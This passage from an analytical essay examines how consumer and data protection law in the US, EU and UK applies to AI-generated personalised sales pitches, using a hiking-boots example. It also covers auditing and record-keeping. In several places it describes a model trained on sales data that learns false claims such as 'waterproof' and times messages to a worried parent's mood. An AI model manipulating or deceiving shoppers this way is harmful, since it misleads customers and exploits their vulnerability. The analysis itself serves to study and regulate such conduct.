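The defence that the shop was only providing information therefore fails for the false pitch. It has some force for the silent pitch on a results page, but much less when an assistant presents the same words as advice. For the timed pitch, the defence is strongest if the shop would have sent the same message to a calm parent at noon, and seems weak if the shop sent it because the parent was worried.

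In *Manipulation, Privacy, & Choice*, Martin (2022) argues that firms threaten people's autonomy and the legitimacy of markets merely by being in a position to manipulate customers. That seems harsh on shops that hold the data and behave well, but customers can't tell them from dishonest ones, which is a good reason to let someone check how shops use the data.

### What an outsider can check

A shopper, journalist or researcher can learn a lot from the text alone, but can't see why the shop sent it.

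| Question | What an outsider can do | What requires access |
|---|---|---|
| Are the product claims true? | Check the specifications or test the boots | Usually nothing |
| Does the pitch mention a payment? | Read it | Nothing |
| Did a payment change the ranking? | Look for suspicious patterns | Contracts, and a new ranking without the payment |
| Do different people get different claims? | Compare test accounts or volunteers' screenshots | A complete record of the pitches |
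| Did the shop time the message to a mood? | Note when it arrived | The rule or score that triggered it |
| Did training reward the false claim? | Guess from the pattern | Training data, rewards and test results |

Test accounts are the most promising method for outsiders. A researcher could set up pairs of accounts that are identical except that one includes two complaints about leaks, then collect many pitches for the same boots from each, since a model's wording varies by chance. But test accounts lack years of real purchases, so they could miss patterns that depend on a long history.

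The timed pitch is much harder to expose. A message sent at eleven at night may follow a schedule that applies to everyone. Even an auditor inside the company may find no label such as "worried parent", because a system trained on sales can learn when to send messages without one. The auditor would then have to change the customer's searches from that evening in a copy of the system and see whether it still sends the message.

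Asking shoppers whether a pitch manipulated them is an unreliable way to find out. Carroll and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand what the system did, and that the question itself can prompt them to say yes. Studying the systems directly is also hard, because companies usually keep them private and have little reason to give access to researchers whose findings could embarrass them.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* measures manipulation by changes in people's beliefs, which researchers can record with volunteers and without the company's help. But honest information changes beliefs too, as when the open pitch rightly persuades someone that the boots would suit light showers. A fairer test would measure how far people's opinion of the boots falls once they learn the full specifications and the payment, although even a large drop could not show whether anyone meant to mislead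 them.

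## What consumer and data protection law requires

A regulator can act on a misleading pitch without deciding whether it is manipulation. Most of the faults in the boots pitch fall under false advertising rules that predate language models and apply no matter who or what wrote the text. These rules generally don't require intent to deceive, so a shop can't defend the word "waterproof" by showing that its model learned to use it from click data and nobody chose it.

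The false reason ("so we chose these") and the invented family ("you hike with your child") are harder cases. How far the law covers them in December 2026 depends on where the shopper lives.

### The American test for a deceptive claim

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act. Its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) treats a claim, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer does.

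The claim "waterproof" meets all three conditions. It is an express claim about how the product performs, and the FTC presumes that such claims are material. Nobody has to prove that the claim harmed a particular customer. A correct specification further down the page may not protect the shop, since many reasonable readers look only at the headline.

Personalisation makes the test stricter. When a seller aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Someone who has complained twice about leaks would probably take "waterproof" as a promise. The more precisely a shop targets customers, the harder it is to argue that they shouldn't have taken the claim seriously.

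The FTC usually doesn't act against obvious exaggeration or subjective claims about things like taste and feel. Much of the praise for sponsored books in the steering experiment was unverifiable, so the FTC would probably leave it alone. But the FTC judges an advertisement as a whole. An assistant that mentions stiffness only for the unsponsored boots could be deceptive even if every statement it makes is true.

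The policy statement also covers opinions that misrepresent their own basis, which fairly describes "so we chose these". Materiality is harder to show, because some shoppers would have bought the boots whatever reason the shop gave. The FTC's presumption that express claims are material helps here too.

The FTC is slower to bring cases over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge, because sellers who need repeat business have little to gain from lying. That reasoning doesn't apply to hiking boots, which are expensive, bought rarely and hard to judge.

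### Whose opinion the pitch expresses

American regulators use the word "endorsement" more narrowly than research papers do. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define it as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or experience of someone "other than the sponsoring advertiser". In one of their examples, a drug company's spokesperson praises a pain remedy without claiming to have used it. This is not an endorsement, because viewers understand that the spokesperson is speaking for the company. For the same reason, a shop's language model is not making an endorsement when it praises the shop's own brand of boots.

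The boots in the running example are sponsored, though. If their maker is the sponsor, the shop is a separate party, and "we chose these waterproof boots for you" sounds like the shop's own opinion. On that reading, the shop is endorsing the boots for money and must disclose the payment if readers wouldn't expect it. The argument could fail if shoppers hear "we chose" as ordinary sales talk. An example about a doctor in a television advertisement gives the argument some support. Viewers expect the company to pay the doctor a fee, but not a share of the sales. Similarly, shoppers expect a shop to profit from what it sells, but may not expect that a maker has paid for first place.

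Whether the text is an endorsement makes little difference for most of the pitch. The Guides are the FTC's advice on how it interprets section 5, which also covers the shop's own claims. In a separate policy statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, the FTC (2016) applies the same test of deception to advertising that people may not recognise as advertising.

A disclosure has to be hard to miss, and online it has to be unavoidable, so a note behind a link marked "more" fails. In an FTC example that fits personalised selling well, a company finds people with high cholesterol who can't read English and sends them an advertisement in their own language, but prints the necessary disclosure in English. The disclosure is inadequate because the FTC judges it from the point of view of the people who received it. A disclosure that meets this standard may still change few decisions, since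 labels had little effect in the experiments on steering.

### Parents who may not exist

An FTC rule on fake reviews and testimonials took effect on 21 October 2024. The rule, whose text is attached to the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), bans businesses from creating a consumer testimonial that materially misrepresents whether the person exists, whether they used the product or what their experience was. A court can impose penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, whereas the FTC generally can't obtain fines for a first breach of section 5 alone.

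Suppose the model had written, "Sarah, a mother of two, wore these for a wet week in Wales and her feet stayed dry." If Sarah doesn't exist, the rule clearly covers the sentence. "Parents love them" names nobody and describes no use of the boots. FTC staff explain that the rule covers what happened when someone used a product, not merely their opinion of it, so this line probably isn't covered. It is still a factual claim that the shop can't support, so section 5 applies.

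A shop that only hosts its customers' reviews isn't liable under the rule for false ones that it neither wrote nor bought. According to the staff guidance, this exemption ends when the shop features a review in its advertising, as it does when a pitch quotes one. Under the Guides, a pitch may paraphrase a real review but not distort it, for example by shortening "stiff for a month, then comfortable" to "comfortable".

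The rule also bars a business from passing off a website, organisation or other entity it controls as a source of independent opinions on products like its own. The FTC's examples are review sites and fake seals of approval. A shop that promoted its own assistant as an independent adviser might also break the rule, although that reading is untested. Shoppers can't sue under the rule, so enforcement depends on the FTC's willingness to act.

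### The rise and fall of the Rytr order

The FTC's best-known case about AI-written praise involved Rytr, a writing tool with a "Testimonial & Review" feature. In its September 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the tool added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so the reviews would almost certainly be false for anyone who published them. Rytr settled, and a December 2024 order banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

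A year later, on 22 December 2025, the FTC set the order aside, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it had to look for orders that unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC concluded in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the complaint had not described a breach of the law.

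The reasoning matters to anyone who sells writing models. The order recognises at least three situations in which a supplier can answer for deception by its customers:

- It gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they then use on consumers.
- Its product is inherently deceptive.
- It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

The complaint alleged that some Rytr users had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, but it did not allege that anyone had published a false one, which is a serious gap. The order is less convincing when it repeats FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson's argument that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils and paper, because a pencil, unlike a language model, doesn't add details of its own.

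On this reasoning, the developer of a general-purpose model faces little legal risk from the boots pitch. A vendor that sells finished pitches faces more, especially if its service changes "water-resistant" to "waterproof". If the shop reports the error and the vendor carries on, the third situation may also apply. Such a vendor's text might go straight to shoppers, whereas Rytr's users decided what to publish.

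The reversal doesn't protect the shop. According to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), the agency is turning from tools that could produce fake reviews to the businesses that publish them. The FTC's warning letter on fake reviews has the same date as the reversal. The letter template's example of misconduct is a company that rewards employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, with no AI involved.

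### European rules on misleading and paid selling

The European Union's main law against unfair selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into its own law. It bans misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices. According to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the directive applies to any trader who targets EU consumers, including those based outside the EU.

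"Waterproof" is a false statement about a main characteristic of the product. The directive covers the false reason better than American law does, because it lists "the motives for the commercial practice" among the subjects on which a trader can mislead. A shop that claims to have chosen the boots because of the rain, when it chose them because of a payment, has misstated its motive. A court would still have to find the statement likely to change the average consumer's decision. For highly personalised selling, the Commission's 2021 guidance allows the test to focus on the individual who received the message.

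The directive treats hiding a commercial purpose as a misleading omission. It also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, including showing search results without disclosing that someone paid for a higher ranking. This ban clearly applies when a shopper types "boots for wet walks" into a search box, but it is less clear whether it applies to a pitch that the shop sends unprompted. The blacklist also bans misrepresenting consumer reviews or social endorsements to promote a product, which could cover the claim "parents love them".

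The Digital Services Act adds duties for online platforms, such as marketplaces where other traders sell, but not for shops that sell only their own stock. Platforms must label each advertisement, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and give the main criteria for showing it to the person who sees it. They must also explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest platforms must offer recommendations that don't use profiling. For the boots, the label might reveal that the shopper saw the advertisement because of a child carrier. It wouldn't have to reveal why the model wrote "waterproof", because the duty covers only the choice of audience.

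The Act also bans deceptive interface design, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the ban excludes anything already covered by the 2005 directive or data protection law. The ban therefore applies to little in a sales pitch.

### How much harm the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban sounds made for the timed pitch, the late-night message to a worried parent. In fact, a regulator would have to establish every link in a long chain:

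1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "aim or effect" in the second step make it easier to apply the ban to a system that has learned its tactics from sales data, although "purposefully" in the first may make it harder. The boots case almost certainly fails at the fourth step, because an unnecessary pair of boots is only an annoyance and a loss of perhaps €150. A parallel ban on exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation has the same harm threshold. According to the Act's preamble, ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful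 manipulation.

A financial assistant could come much closer to falling under the ban, because steering like that in the investment experiment could cost someone with a large pension pot far more than the price of a pair of boots. The ban also covers harm to groups of people, so a regulator might add up many small losses from one system, but the text includes no method for doing so.

### The family detail

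"You hike with your child" is the only false claim that the shopper can check immediately. Consumer law protects people from being misled, and a shopper without children isn't misled by this claim. Data protection law deals with the mistake more directly.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a shop's guess about an identifiable customer is personal data, just as a fact would be. The shop must take reasonable steps to keep the guess accurate, and it must show it to the customer on request and correct it if it is wrong. The customer can also object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason. The shop must then stop using their data for direct marketing and any related profiling, though it could still show them a generic pitch.

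A separate right limits decisions made entirely by machines, but only if they have legal or similarly significant effects, which a boots pitch won't.

Stricter rules cover data about sensitive matters such as health, sexual orientation and religion. A shop usually needs explicit consent to use such data for marketing. Having a small child is not on the list, but a pregnancy would presumably count as health data. In the *Lindenapotheke* case of 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if it is only probable that the medicine is for the customer. A shop therefore can't avoid the rule by arguing that the product might have been a gift. The ruling concerned medicines, and it is uncertain whether it extends to products such as a sharps container or a box of prenatal vitamins.

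The United States has no general federal data protection law. Several states let people opt out of targeted advertising, but some of these rights are limited. Virginia's, for example, doesn't cover advertisements based on what people do on a company's own website, so a shop there could keep using a customer's purchases on its site to write sales pitches after the customer had opted out.

### The British version

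The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the country's older rules on unfair selling in April 2025. Lewis Silkin's *The consumer law revolution continues in the EU* (2025) noted the Act's arrival that month. The new rules keep the European categories of misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, and also ban fake reviews outright.

Two differences matter for the boots. The British test covers false information about a product, a trader or any other matter relevant to the decision to buy, so a court need not fit "so we chose these" into a narrower category. The Act also recognises that people's circumstances can make them vulnerable, which gives a worried parent a better argument against the timed pitch than a fixed list of weaknesses would.

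The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide, without going to court, that a business has broken these rules and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Britain has kept the right to object to direct marketing. In March 2025, Meta settled a claim by the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll by agreeing to stop using her personal data to target her with advertisements. The settlement set no legal precedent.

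### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission could investigate some large cross-border cases itself and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's estimate that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including lost time.

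The proposal is not yet law. Duball (2026), in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, still lists it among the Commission's proposals on 23 November. If the Parliament and the member states adopt it, it would apply 12 months after entering into force.

The ban on deceptive or manipulative interfaces would extend from platforms to every trader with a website or app. This could help against the timed pitch, if a message on someone's phone counts as part of an interface. The article on personalised advertising would not cover the boots pitch, which was written for an adult from shopping records. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the article would ban profiling that uses sensitive data or that targets people whom the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised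 advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but the article does not include it.

Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the proposal's recognition that personal circumstances, as well as age or disability, can make people vulnerable. However, the circumstances must be serious enough to impair the consumer's judgment, and one anxious evening may not qualify. They leave open whether the proposal would protect people well enough when AI agents are involved.

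### Who answers for each claim

| Claim | United States | EU and UK | Who answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Waterproof" | Deceptive | Misleading | The shop, and the brand if it supplied the word |
| "Parents love them" | Deceptive without evidence; a fake testimonial only if it seems to come from real people | Misleading without evidence | The shop |
| Hidden payment | Deceptive if readers wouldn't expect it and would care | Misleading omission, and clearest in search results | The shop, and perhaps the brand |
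| "So we chose these" | Misstates the basis of an opinion | Misstates the shop's motive | The shop |
| "You hike with your child" | Little protection | Mainly a data protection matter | The shop |

The shop is listed first in every row because it sends the message and decides how to use the customer's data. It can't pass this responsibility to the model. A contract may let the shop recover money from a vendor, but the shop is still responsible to the shopper.

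The maker's liability depends on what it supplied and knew. In one of the FTC's examples, a drug company hides an unfavourable study from a dermatologist, who then calls its product "clinically proven". The company is liable for the claim, but the dermatologist isn't. A maker that gave the shop a false specification would be in a similar position. Here the shop's own records describe the boots as water-resistant, so the shop can't blame the maker. But if the pitch is an endorsement, the maker may be liable for the shop's false claim even though it didn't write the pitch, because the FTC expects advertisers to monitor their endorsers.

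Under the GDPR, the model's provider usually processes customers' data on the shop's behalf and has narrower duties than the shop. It becomes fully responsible if it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training another model.

The law protects customers least from false reasons when no one has paid to influence the ranking. Suppose the boots rank first because of their embedding, and the model adds an invented reason, "because you hike in the rain". The shop has hidden no payment and the boots may suit the customer well, so it would be hard to show that the invented reason changed anyone's decision. None of these rules covers preference inconsistency, so the shop may also praise the boots' weight to someone who doesn't care about it.

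### Keeping proof of a text that only one person saw

The only copies of a personalised pitch may be on one customer's phone and in the shop's logs. Section 5 of the FTC Act doesn't generally require shops to keep copies of their advertisements. The Rytr order, since vacated, imposed record-keeping duties. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI* (2025) describes such duties as typical of FTC settlements, but they bind only the company that settles.

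In the US, the FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. In the EU, courts and authorities can ask a trader to prove a factual claim, and treat the claim as false if the proof is missing or too weak. The GDPR also requires the shop to be able to show that it handles personal data lawfully. The largest online platforms must keep each advertisement in a public archive until a year after it last appeared. However, an archive built for campaigns may be hard to search when each advertisement has a million wordings.

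For the boots, a useful record would contain the following:

- the exact text, with the time and the reason for sending it
- the product facts and profile entries that the model received
- the versions of the model and prompt
- the boots' rank with and without the maker's payment
- the result of any check on the claims

Storage needs don't justify failing to keep the messages, since the 2.7 million in the phone trial would take up about half a gigabyte at 200 characters each. Checking them is harder. If one pitch in 1,000 contains a false claim, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 90% chance of seeing none, and would have to read about 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Searching every stored pitch for "waterproof" and comparing the results with the specifications would work much better, at least for false claims that someone has thought to look for.

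A complete log is also a detailed record of people's lives, and the GDPR requires shops to keep no more personal data than they need, for no longer than they need it. A shop could approve product claims in advance and number them. The log could then store "claim 12, version 3" with a customer code, and the profile entries could be kept separately for a shorter time. The shop shouldn't delete everything at the end of the returns period, though, because some buyers will discover a leak only after that.
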